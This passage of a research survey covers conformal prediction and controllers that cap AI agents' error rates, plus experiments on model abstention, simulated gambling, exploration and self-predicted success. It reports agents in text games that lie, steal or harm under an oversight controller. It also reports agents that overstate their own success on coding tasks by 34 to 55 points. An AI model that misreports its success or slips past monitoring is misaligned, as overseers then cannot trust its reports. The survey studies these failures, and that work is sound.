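3. For a new job with a predicted time of 40 minutes, output every time within 12 minutes of it, from 28 to 52.

This works if the old jobs and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new job's error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. It has a 90% probability of ranking in the first 90, and when it does, the interval contains the true time.

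The argument holds even for a poor model, whose larger errors produce wider intervals. For a multiple-choice question, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the set contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. Overconfidence changes the cut-off, but the coverage stays at 90%.

That 90% is an average over cases. If four-fifths of the jobs are easy, the sets could contain the truth 98% of the time on those and only 58% of the time on the rest. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual input if the data may follow any continuous distribution.

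### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. The system, KnowNo, might receive the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. KnowNo keeps the options above a cut-off calibrated on 400 example scenarios. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it, and otherwise it asks for help. With a cut-off of 20%, it would act if the two bowls had probabilities of 85% and 10%, but ask if they had 50% and 40%.

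A robot that is right 90% of the time at each of five independent steps completes only 59% of its tasks. KnowNo therefore scores a whole sequence of steps by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step in it, and calibrates the cut-off on these scores.

In one experiment, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, which it knew only in part. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked for help at 58% of steps, while a method that used the same probabilities without calibration asked at 72% to reach the same rate of correct plans. The robot using KnowNo still needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

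A second experiment, with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, had a target of 85%. The robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and it assumes that the robot can carry out the plan and that the person gives correct help.

Better confidence estimates let the robot ask for help less often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some answer letters, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

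The target error rate covers all tasks, including those where a person helped. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone about a third of the time, so a 15% target would allow it to be wrong in up to 45% of the cases it handled alone. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that, for models that can decline to answer, the error rate among the answers they give is more useful than the share of all questions they answer wrongly.

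### Adaptive conformal inference

KnowNo's cut-off stays fixed after calibration, so its guarantee lapses if the robot moves to a different kitchen. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaces the fixed setting with a state-based controller. Its state is a working error level a, which determines the size of the next set. After each step it applies

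a′ = a + γ × (target − error)

where the error is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it did not. (Here γ is a step size and not a discount factor.) With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers a by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005. If a starts at 0.1, one miss brings it to 0.055, so the next set aims for 94.5% coverage and is wider. Three misses in a row bring it to −0.035. A level below zero makes the set include every possible answer, and it takes eight steps for a to rise above zero again.

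For any starting level a and any number of steps T, the average error satisfies

|average error − target| ≤ (max(a, 1 − a) + γ) / (γT)

With the same settings, the gap after 1,000 steps is at most 0.95/50 = 0.019.

The proof adds up all the updates, which shows that the gap equals the total change in a, divided by γT. That change is limited however long the agent runs, because a stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When a falls below 0, the set contains everything, so the next step cannot be an error and a must rise. When a exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next step must be an error and a must fall. The proof depends only on how the controller works, so it holds even if an adversary picks the data.

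The same argument gives a tighter limit on how far the error rate can exceed the target. Excess errors lower a, which starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.05, so the excess after 1,000 steps is at most 0.15/50 = 0.003, or 103 errors where the target allows 100.

However, a useless controller could also satisfy the bound. If it outputs the set of all possible answers nine times out of ten and an empty set the other time, its error rate is exactly 10%. Evaluators should therefore look at the size of the sets as well as the error rate, just as they should pair ECE with a measure of discrimination.

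Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target error rate of 10% and γ = 0.005. For the four stocks they highlight, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. They picked these four because a version with a fixed error level did much worse on them. That version failed badly on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

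A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the sets swing more. At γ = 0.005 the sets are steadier, but the bound takes about 9,500 steps to fall to 0.019. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, proved that some of this instability is unavoidable. Even a perfect method, with exactly a 10% chance of error at every step, would have an error count with a standard deviation of 30 over 10,000 steps. With γ = 0.05, adaptive conformal inference must keep the count within 19 of the target, which it can do only by making later sets too wide after more errors than expected and too narrow after fewer. Gui and colleagues also found that a method can have accurate coverage at each step and a long-run guarantee together, as long as the permitted gap between the error rate and its target shrinks no faster than 1/√T.

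### The same update applied to decisions

An agent needs to choose actions, and a set of possible answers is often only a detour. Conformal decision theory, from Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), applies the update directly to how boldly the agent acts:

boldness′ = boldness + η × (target − loss)

where the loss is between 0 and 1 and η is the step size. A prediction set always has a safe extreme, since it can include everything. An agent may not, so the theory assumes one: a boldness level at or below which the average loss over any K steps is no higher than the target. K allows for a robot that needs time to stop. The average loss after t steps is then at most

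target + [(starting boldness − safe boldness)/η + K] / t

In one simulation, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt. Boldness is the speed of the belt, from 0 to 1, and the loss is the share of grasps that fail. If the belt starts at half speed with η = 0.05, and stopping it makes it safe immediately, the failure rate after 2,000 steps can exceed its 5% target by at most 11/2,000, or about half a percentage point. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the controller kept failures within 5% and did as well as a rule given the right speed in advance. A bandit algorithm that maximised successful grasps exceeded the limit.

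The controller limits losses but does not guarantee good results otherwise. In a stock-trading simulation, it kept losses at the chosen threshold whether the forecasting model was good or bad, but it earned good returns only with the good model.

In another test, a robot had to cross a busy area without hitting pedestrians, whose movements came from a real video. The controller adjusted how heavily the robot's planner weighted distance from people. The target was an average of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

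| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Avoids adaptive prediction sets (step size 0.1) | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Controller, η = 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |

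Lekeufack and colleagues conclude that the controller is safe if η is high enough, and it was clearly faster than planning around prediction sets. But every planner in the table met the 2-metre target, including the one that ignored people and hit someone, so the guarantee did nothing to prevent collisions here. The benefit came from the controller's quick response when somebody came close, and the evidence for that is a single scene.

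### Language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies this update to an agent that plays text adventure games with opportunities to lie, steal or harm. The controller sets how heavily the agent penalises actions that differ from the safest one available. Over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produced violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without the controller. At the 15% target, the agent scored about as well as the uncontrolled one (55.5 against 54.0), but at 5% its score fell to 39.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the game and, in separate calls, detected the violations, so the controller could not respond to any that the model missed.

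Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, controlled the error rate among the answers a model gives, using only thumbs up or down as feedback. Their system uses a bandit algorithm to choose among 1,000 confidence thresholds. The system can learn about many thresholds from one rating, because if an answer with confidence 0.7 is wrong, every threshold up to 0.7 would have allowed that answer. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a 10% target, about 11% of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong, compared with 19% when it answered everything.

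When two sets of trivia questions were mixed, 16% to 21% of the answers were wrong on the harder set but only 5% to 7% on the easier one, a gap that the overall error rate didn't show. A user who asks only hard questions would therefore see about twice the target rate. A smaller model rated the answers, and in a check on the harder set it disagreed with human annotators on about 8% of them. That is nearly as large as the target error rate, so the true error rates could be noticeably different.

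For free text, a system can build the set from sampled answers grouped by meaning, as in semantic entropy. But *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that the set cannot contain an answer the model never produced. If the right answer is among the samples for only 80% of questions, no cut-off will give 90% coverage. KnowNo avoids this limit with its "not listed" option, but it then has to ask a person.

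### Errors that a long-run average permits

A controller can keep its long-run error rate near the target and still make many errors in a row. For example, with a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, adaptive conformal inference raises a from 0.1 to 0.5 over 800 easy steps without a miss, which makes the sets narrow. If conditions then turn hostile, the agent can miss 112 times in a row before its sets include everything. Its average error rate over the 912 steps is 12%, well within the bound. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a variant that also responds to the size of each error. Under its assumptions, including a limit on error size, at least nine successes follow every miss when the target is 10%.

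These controllers also need prompt feedback on their errors. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that if each result arrives ten steps late, the update splits into ten interleaved sequences, with the result of step 1 setting the level for step 11, and so on. Each sequence gets only 100 of the 1,000 steps, so applying the original bound to each one raises the possible gap from 0.019 to 0.19. If all results feed a single shared setting, as in the method of Overman and Bayati, a ten-step delay adds only about one percentage point to the limit on excess losses over 1,000 steps. However, *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that this approach may overshoot, because the controller issues several predictions before the effect of an update can be measured.

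Feedback may also be missing. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents a version that keeps its long-run coverage when results arrive only some of the time. An undetected failure is worse than a missing result, because the controller counts it as a success and lets the agent take more risks. If half of an agent's failures go undetected, a controller with a 5% target will let the true error rate approach 10%.

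An error rate also doesn't measure how bad the errors are. A coding agent that fails on 1% of its tasks meets a 1% target whether the failures are typing errors or deleted databases. A designer can assign a larger loss to the worse outcome, but the guarantee still covers only the average loss. The update also makes rare disasters hard to control. Boldness rises after every step without a loss, so if disasters are the only losses, the agent keeps getting bolder until one happens. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions separately.

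The bound is also uninformative for the first few steps, when the controller may not yet have made a mistake to learn from. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05, it allows a gap of 19 after one step, although the largest possible gap is 0.9, and it drops below 0.9 only at step 22.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calibrating before the new behaviour begins. The method starts with an old policy whose risk is acceptable and a new one that looks likely to earn higher rewards but may be unsafe. It caps how many times more likely the agent can be to take an action than the old policy. Suppose the old policy takes an action 2% of the time, the new one would take it 60% of the time, and the cap is 5. The agent's probability is then 5 × 2% = 10%, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The method reweights data from the old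 policy to estimate the violation rate under each cap, then raises the cap as far as the operator's tolerance allows.

In a simulated task modelled on the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of the uncontrolled agent's proposals soon broke the constraints. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the agent wasted fewer attempts. The method requires an old policy that is safe enough and situations that stay similar to those in its record. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so even with a tolerance of 1%, the agent's first action could do irreversible harm.

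## How language models use confidence when they answer, bet and explore

An agent should abstain more often when its confidence is low and when mistakes would be serious. Language models often abstain more when their confidence is low, but the evidence that they respond to how serious a mistake would be is much weaker. Three recent sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results on this, partly because they tested different things.

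### Abstention in four phases

Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment, mostly with GPT-4o and 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. In phase one, the model had to pick one of four answers, and the researchers recorded its temperature-scaled token probability as its confidence. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

In phase two, the same questions came with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence from phase one predicted when it would abstain. On a fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence. Around that point, 10 more percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

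Confidence had about ten times as much effect on abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia. It was the best predictor tested, but it left much of the model's behaviour unexplained. The curve's pseudo-R², a measure of fit where 0 means no better than a constant abstention rate, was only 0.11. Verbal confidence improved the prediction in all four models tested, which fits the evidence that verbal confidence partly reflects commitment.

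Phase three used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained 28.2% of the time without it. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As the model answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

In phase four, the prompt told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction literally. In the fitted model, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

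threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of 46%. If the prompt set a threshold of 70%, GPT-4o should answer at 80% confidence, but the fit implies that it would abstain about two-thirds of the time.

### The objection to the steering experiment

Kumaran and colleagues derived the steering direction from the margin between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. They averaged the model's internal activity over 25 questions with a large margin and subtracted the average over 25 with a small one. The probability of the best answer averaged 64% in the large-margin group and 29% in the small-margin group, while the probability of abstaining averaged 12% and 27%. The direction therefore mixes confidence in an answer with reluctance to abstain, and steering along it might simply make the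 model less likely to abstain.

One reply is their mediation analysis, which attributes 67% of the effect of steering to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given confidence.

This does not settle the matter, because the measured shift includes the probability of abstaining. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 40%, abstaining has 45%, and the other answers share 15%. If steering only halves the weight on abstaining, the probabilities rescale to 52% for the best answer and 29% for abstaining. The model now answers, and the analysis would count the 12-point rise as a shift in confidence, even though the best answer is no more likely relative to the other answers than before.

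Kumaran's later steering experiment answers this objection better. It used a direction derived from activity recorded before any prompt mentioned abstaining, so the direction could not encode the probability of abstaining. Steering Gemma 4 along this direction still changed how often it abstained. Kumaran claims only that the model's stated rating and its decision reflect a shared internal state, not that the rating causes the decision.

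### Penalties that barely change abstention

Wang and colleagues built a test called RiskEval, in which the prompt includes the penalty λ for a wrong answer. The penalty can be as high as 100 times the reward for a right answer. They used three sets of questions, the hardest of which was Humanity's Last Exam.

The models' abstention rates and stated confidence barely changed with the penalty. The researchers also calculated what each model would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence reached the optimal threshold, λ/(1 + λ). The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 91%. The scores are normalised for the size of the penalty.

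| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Enforcing the threshold raised every model's score, but all the scores were still below 0, the score a model would get by always abstaining. GPT-5-nano probably improved so much because its confidence was usually far below 91%, so the rule made it abstain on nearly everything. Its improvement shows that it had been answering when it should have abstained, but not that its confidence could identify the questions worth answering.

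Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched the optimal rule 62% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-5-nano, but it scored much worse when the researchers enforced the rule. Its confidence was so inflated (an expected calibration error of 0.73) that many wrong answers passed the threshold.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, which made almost no difference.

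### Contracts with a fixed stake

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming jobs. For each job, the model saw all its earlier results, estimated its chance of success, and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. On average, a model would earn nothing by accepting every job and 50 cents per job offered by accepting only the ones it could do.

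All the models stayed overconfident, but some changed their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many jobs as before and made almost no profit.

Most of this gain came from accepting fewer jobs, not from better discrimination. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on half the jobs and succeeds at 70% of them, and reports 80% on the rest and succeeds at 30%. If it accepts every job, it breaks even. If it accepts only the jobs it rates at 95%, it earns 40 cents on each, or 20 cents per job offered. Its confidence estimates are the same in both cases.

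Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their overoptimistic estimates. For each level of a model's winnings, they found the confidence cut-off that best separated the jobs it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all the decisions.

They then calculated the utility function that each model's cut-offs imply and found that, by this measure, every model was risk-averse. A risk-neutral agent would have a cut-off of 50%. An agent with a cut-off of 70% acts as if losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one (0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3).

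This is a lenient test of rationality. If a model accepts 95% of jobs, a cut-off of zero reproduces 95% of its decisions, even if the model ignores its own confidence. The models also wrote their estimate and decision in the same reply, which may have made the two more consistent. The researchers checked that each utility function rises with wealth, but any cut-off between 0 and 100% guarantees this.

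The evidence for risk aversion also assumes that the model acts on the probability it states. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its acceptance rate much more than its stated chance of success, which Barkan and colleagues treat as a sign of strong risk aversion. But the model may have learned from its failures that jobs it rates at 80% succeed only half the time, without changing the number it reports. In that case, it could decline those jobs without being averse to risk.

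### Why the results differ

The contract results and RiskEval are compatible. A model that answers above 70% confidence and abstains below it would look consistent when every job has a $1 stake, but unresponsive when the penalty rises from 1 to 100, because its cut-off is fixed. Phase two of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment also used a single set of instructions, so it could not show whether the cut-off moves. Phase four does conflict with RiskEval, because abstention rose with the stated threshold in phase four but barely responded to the penalty in RiskEval.

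#### Stating the threshold

One possible reason is that phase four gave the model a threshold, while RiskEval required it to work one out. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives the most direct test, with 12 versions of small open models. The prompts stated a threshold t and a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t.

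These models did not follow the threshold they were given. With t at 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But raising t from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it. On up to 40% of the questions, a model's choices were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. For example, a model might decline to answer at a low threshold but answer at a higher one.

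In another test, the prompt also stated the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The threshold's effect was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means the model ignores the threshold and 1 means it follows the rule exactly. The arithmetic of converting a penalty into a threshold therefore doesn't explain these models' difficulty.

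Larger models respond more to stated thresholds and penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that in Kalai and colleagues' own test, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold t rose, though at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. It also describes a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues (not the team behind DRL-ORA) in which frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, so models can respond to a penalty without being given a threshold. But they made better choices when the experimenters split the problem into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score, so converting a penalty into a threshold may still cause some of the difficulty.

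#### Wording and choice of model

The wording of the abstention option may matter more. In phase four, abstaining meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more useful than scoring 0 points.

Gemma 3 27B also shows how much the result can depend on the prompt. With the wording Kumaran and colleagues used for GPT-4o, it looked much like the models in RiskEval. It abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically detectable effect. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%.

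Differences between models probably explain less of the conflict. Both experiments included closely related versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models, although RiskEval's Qwen model reasoned before answering and the other Qwen model did not. RiskEval's questions included problems that need long reasoning, while Kumaran and colleagues tested recall of facts.

A fair comparison would give the same model the same questions in two prompts, one with a penalty of 9 and the other with a threshold of 90%, and would offer the option to abstain in the same words in both.

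### Betting after a loss

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, let models choose how much to risk, whereas the researchers set the stakes in the experiments on abstention and contracts. Six models started with $100 and played a simulated slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so every bet lost 10% on average. The models could stop at any time, and an agent maximising its average winnings would not play at all.

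When every bet was $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, between 5% and 72% did. After a loss, the bet as a share of the remaining money rose by an average of 58% with free betting and 10% with fixed bets. The share rose with fixed bets only because a loss leaves less money, so a $10 bet goes from 10% of $100 to 11% of $90.

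Larger bets do not fully explain the difference. In a further test, three models either had to bet a fixed amount every round or could choose any bet up to that amount. At all four amounts tested, the bankruptcy rate averaged over the models was higher when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 8B one more freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
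|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% |
| Model picks one stake up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| Model picks a new stake up to $70 each round | 85% |
| Model picks a new stake up to its whole balance each round | 80% |

They conclude that the danger comes from choosing a new bet after a loss. Being able to revise the bet clearly matters, but it also makes the game last longer. With a fixed stake, the model usually stopped after its first loss, while with revisable bets it played about 16 rounds. Losing $70 also leaves only $30, which is less than another full stake, so the size of the stake may itself have discouraged the model from continuing. In a repeat of the comparison, the model placed a bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games, so some of the gap comes from games in which it never bet.

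#### Self-set goals

A second game offered a safe exit and three gambles that all lost money on average. Asking the models to set their own goal nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. Telling them to maximise their reward had no such effect. With a self-set goal, the models also picked the most variable gamble in 38% to 42% of choices, compared with 26% to 32% without one.

Taking more risk to reach a goal can be rational. On the slot machine, an agent that needs to turn $100 into $300 has a 30% chance if it bets everything once, but only about an 8% chance if it bets $10 at a time, so a fixed target in a losing game favours large bets. This doesn't explain why the models kept raising their targets. An agent that raises its target whenever it gets close has no stopping point. The models raised their targets in nearly half the games with a goal prompt and in 11% to 17%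 of the others.

In the slot machine task, some models went bankrupt more often when they could bet freely. Explicitly telling them to maximise expected value made this increase smaller in each of these models, so at least some of their risk-taking depended on the instructions rather than on a fixed preference.

#### Internal directions that change the bet

Lee and colleagues also looked inside two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, for what caused the bets. They first trained a predictor to estimate from a model's internal activity how aggressively it was betting. Pushing the activity along the direction the predictor relied on did not change the bets.

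They then built another direction by comparing rounds where the model made unusually large bets, given its balance and the stage of the game, with rounds where it made unusually small ones. Adding this direction raised the bets in both models, and removing it lowered the average bet by 3.7% of the balance in Gemma and 5.2% in Llama. Random directions of the same size had less effect.

A signal that predicts risk-taking may therefore be useless for controlling it. The successful direction has a limitation similar to the one in Kumaran and colleagues' first steering experiment, because it was derived from the behaviour it was meant to change. It shows that something inside the model sets the size of the bet, but that could be confidence in winning, a preference for risk or a tendency to write larger numbers. The researchers also chose the layers where the direction had the largest effect.

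The direction partly worked across games. In Gemma, seven of ten combinations of direction and game changed the behaviour as predicted, but the researchers had decided in advance that eight were needed to pass.

### Exploration that stays close to home

Exploration also requires an agent to act on its uncertainty, but by seeking out what it doesn't know. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models searched seven datasets of chemical reactions, proteins and materials for the best candidates. In one task, the model could combine bases, ligands, solvents, concentrations and temperatures in 1,728 ways. In each of ten rounds, it chose five combinations to test and saw the results before choosing again.

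To measure exploration, the researchers fitted a Gaussian process to the results and recorded its uncertainty about each candidate the language model chose. They compared the language models with standard statistical methods, including one that adds an exploration bonus of two standard deviations to each candidate's predicted value. The language models picked less uncertain candidates than any of the methods that predict values, even a greedy one that ignores uncertainty. Their choices usually differed only slightly from candidates they had already tested. Turning on reasoning made this tendency stronger.

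The models, however, mentioned exploring in their written reasoning in 92% of cases, according to an automated judge. The strength of this stated intention did not correlate with how new or rare the chosen candidates were, and correlated only weakly with how many new options they covered.

Akke and colleagues interpret this as a lack of ability, with the models trying to explore but failing to identify the candidates that would teach them most. Two results support this. Telling the models to explore did not change any measure of exploration, but giving them a tool that estimated uncertainty made their choices follow their stated intentions more closely.

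They trace the problem to the list of past results in the prompt. When they removed the list and left the model with only the tool, it chose candidates about as uncertain as those picked by Thompson sampling, a method that draws one plausible set of values from the agent's beliefs and picks the best candidate under those values. The model's stated intentions also matched its choices better. However, the model relied more on the tool's suggestions, so some of the exploration may have come from the tool.

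Exploring more did not clearly improve results, perhaps because local search works well on some datasets. The models did not reliably beat the best statistical method for each dataset, with or without reasoning or tools.

Akke and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs from their reasoning and found that the models also tended to overreact to new results. A rational agent can't predict which way its next observation will move its beliefs, because if it expected to become more optimistic, it should already be more optimistic. The first results moved the models' beliefs about three times as far as later ones did. An agent that updates this strongly can settle on a promising region after a few lucky results and spend the rest of its budget there.

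### Fitted risk preferences in a foraging game

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared Llama 3.3 70B with 764 people in a game about foraging near a predator. The player chose one of nine locations. Location x paid x² points, but locations further out carried a higher risk of an attack, which cost 10 points. Players had to learn these risks from experience. The researchers fitted each player's choices with a formula for the value of a location:

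value = s · r^θ − (1 − s) · 10^θ

Here s is the learned chance of staying safe, r is the reward and θ is the risk preference. A θ of 1 is risk-neutral, and lower values mean more caution. At location 5, for example, the reward of 25 is 2.5 times the possible loss, but at θ = 0.65 it counts for only 1.8 times as much as the loss.

The table compares the human players with 100 runs of the model that had no instructions about personality. The first three rows come from the last 60 of 120 solo rounds. Standard deviations between players are in brackets.

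| | Llama 3.3 70B | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average location | 4.26 (0.70) | 4.94 (1.36) |
| Rounds with an attack | 24% | 33% |
| Points per round | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| Fitted θ | 0.65 (0.19) | 0.74 (0.33) |
| Fitted learning rate | 0.71 (0.29) | 0.53 (0.34) |

The model was more cautious than the average person but earned about as many points. Its average θ differed from the human average by only about a quarter of the standard deviation among people, so many people were more cautious than the model. The model's runs also varied much less than people did.

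The lower variation is unsurprising, because the 100 runs use one model and differ only in chance events and sampling. Okada and colleagues also fixed the amount of randomness in their choice formula, so if the model chose more consistently than people did, that difference could have affected the fitted θ.

Changing the prompt shifted the model's behavior by much more than the gap between the model and people. When the researchers prompted the same model with a risk-averse personality, its average location was 3.11 and predators attacked in 15% of rounds. With a risk-seeking personality, its average location was 7.18 and predators attacked in 58% of rounds. A fitted risk preference therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and an operator who changes the prompt would have to measure the preference again.

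## How well agents predict their own success on long tasks

When a language model answers one question, an evaluator can compare its stated confidence with whether the answer is correct. An agent that repairs software or researches a topic may take dozens of steps, and evaluators usually score only the final result. The agent's confidence therefore has to account for steps it has not yet taken and mistakes it has not noticed.

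### From steps to whole tasks

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which have to be right, and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Small errors in an agent's confidence about each step compound over a long task. If an agent estimates that each step of a 20-step task has a 98% chance of success when the true figure is 95%, it will expect to complete 67% of such tasks but complete only 36%.

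Real steps are rarely independent, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of an agent's 20-step tasks have steps that never fail and the other half have steps that succeed 96% of the time, the average is still 98%, but the agent completes 72% of its tasks. Mistakes also cluster, because later steps build on earlier ones. An agent that misreads a file format may write the wrong parser and then the wrong tests for it. If each mistake causes two more steps to fail and 98% of steps are correct on average, about 87% of tasks have no mistakes.

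An agent may also repair its mistakes. If it repairs half of them in time, the error rate per step falls to 1% and the overall success rate rises to 82%. The overall rate can fall below 67%, for instance if the 98% success rate per step was measured on short tasks and the later steps of long tasks are harder.

Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that it may be unclear whether a particular step was right, because a long task usually has many valid solutions and several actions may be correct at the same point. Hathidara therefore trained a small agent's confidence at each step on the task's final outcome, which reduced its expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

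### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates of success at several points in the same task. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. Separate agents, built on the same model as the agent doing the task, estimated its chance of success. One saw only the task and the existing code, others saw the record of the work at three points along the way, and another reviewed the finished patch.

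The true success rates were 35% for GPT, 22% for Gemini and 27% for Claude. The table gives the models' average predictions and how well their individual predictions separated successes from failures.

| Time of estimate | GPT: predicted | GPT: AUROC | Gemini: predicted | Gemini: AUROC | Claude: predicted | Claude: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
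| 25% through | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| 50% through | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 75% through | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
| After the work | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
| After, asked to find bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |

The predictions agents made after attempting the tasks were 34 to 55 percentage points higher than their true success rates. With 100 tasks, those rates have standard errors of 4 to 5 points, so chance cannot explain gaps that large.

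Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but the drop was nearly useless as a warning of failure. Average confidence in successful runs stayed within 5 points of the average in failed runs. Claude's confidence even fell slightly further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so stopping its runs whenever confidence fell would have ended successful runs as well as failing ones.

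Whether agents' confidence rises or falls during a task seems to depend on the set-up. In the earlier study that offered models programming contracts, several models grew more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Kaddour and colleagues, however, asked agents about signs of confusion during the work, which may have encouraged doubt. The agent that reviewed the finished patch had not seen the difficulties in producing it, which may be why Claude's average estimate jumped from 17% back to 61%.

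#### Less information and wide intervals

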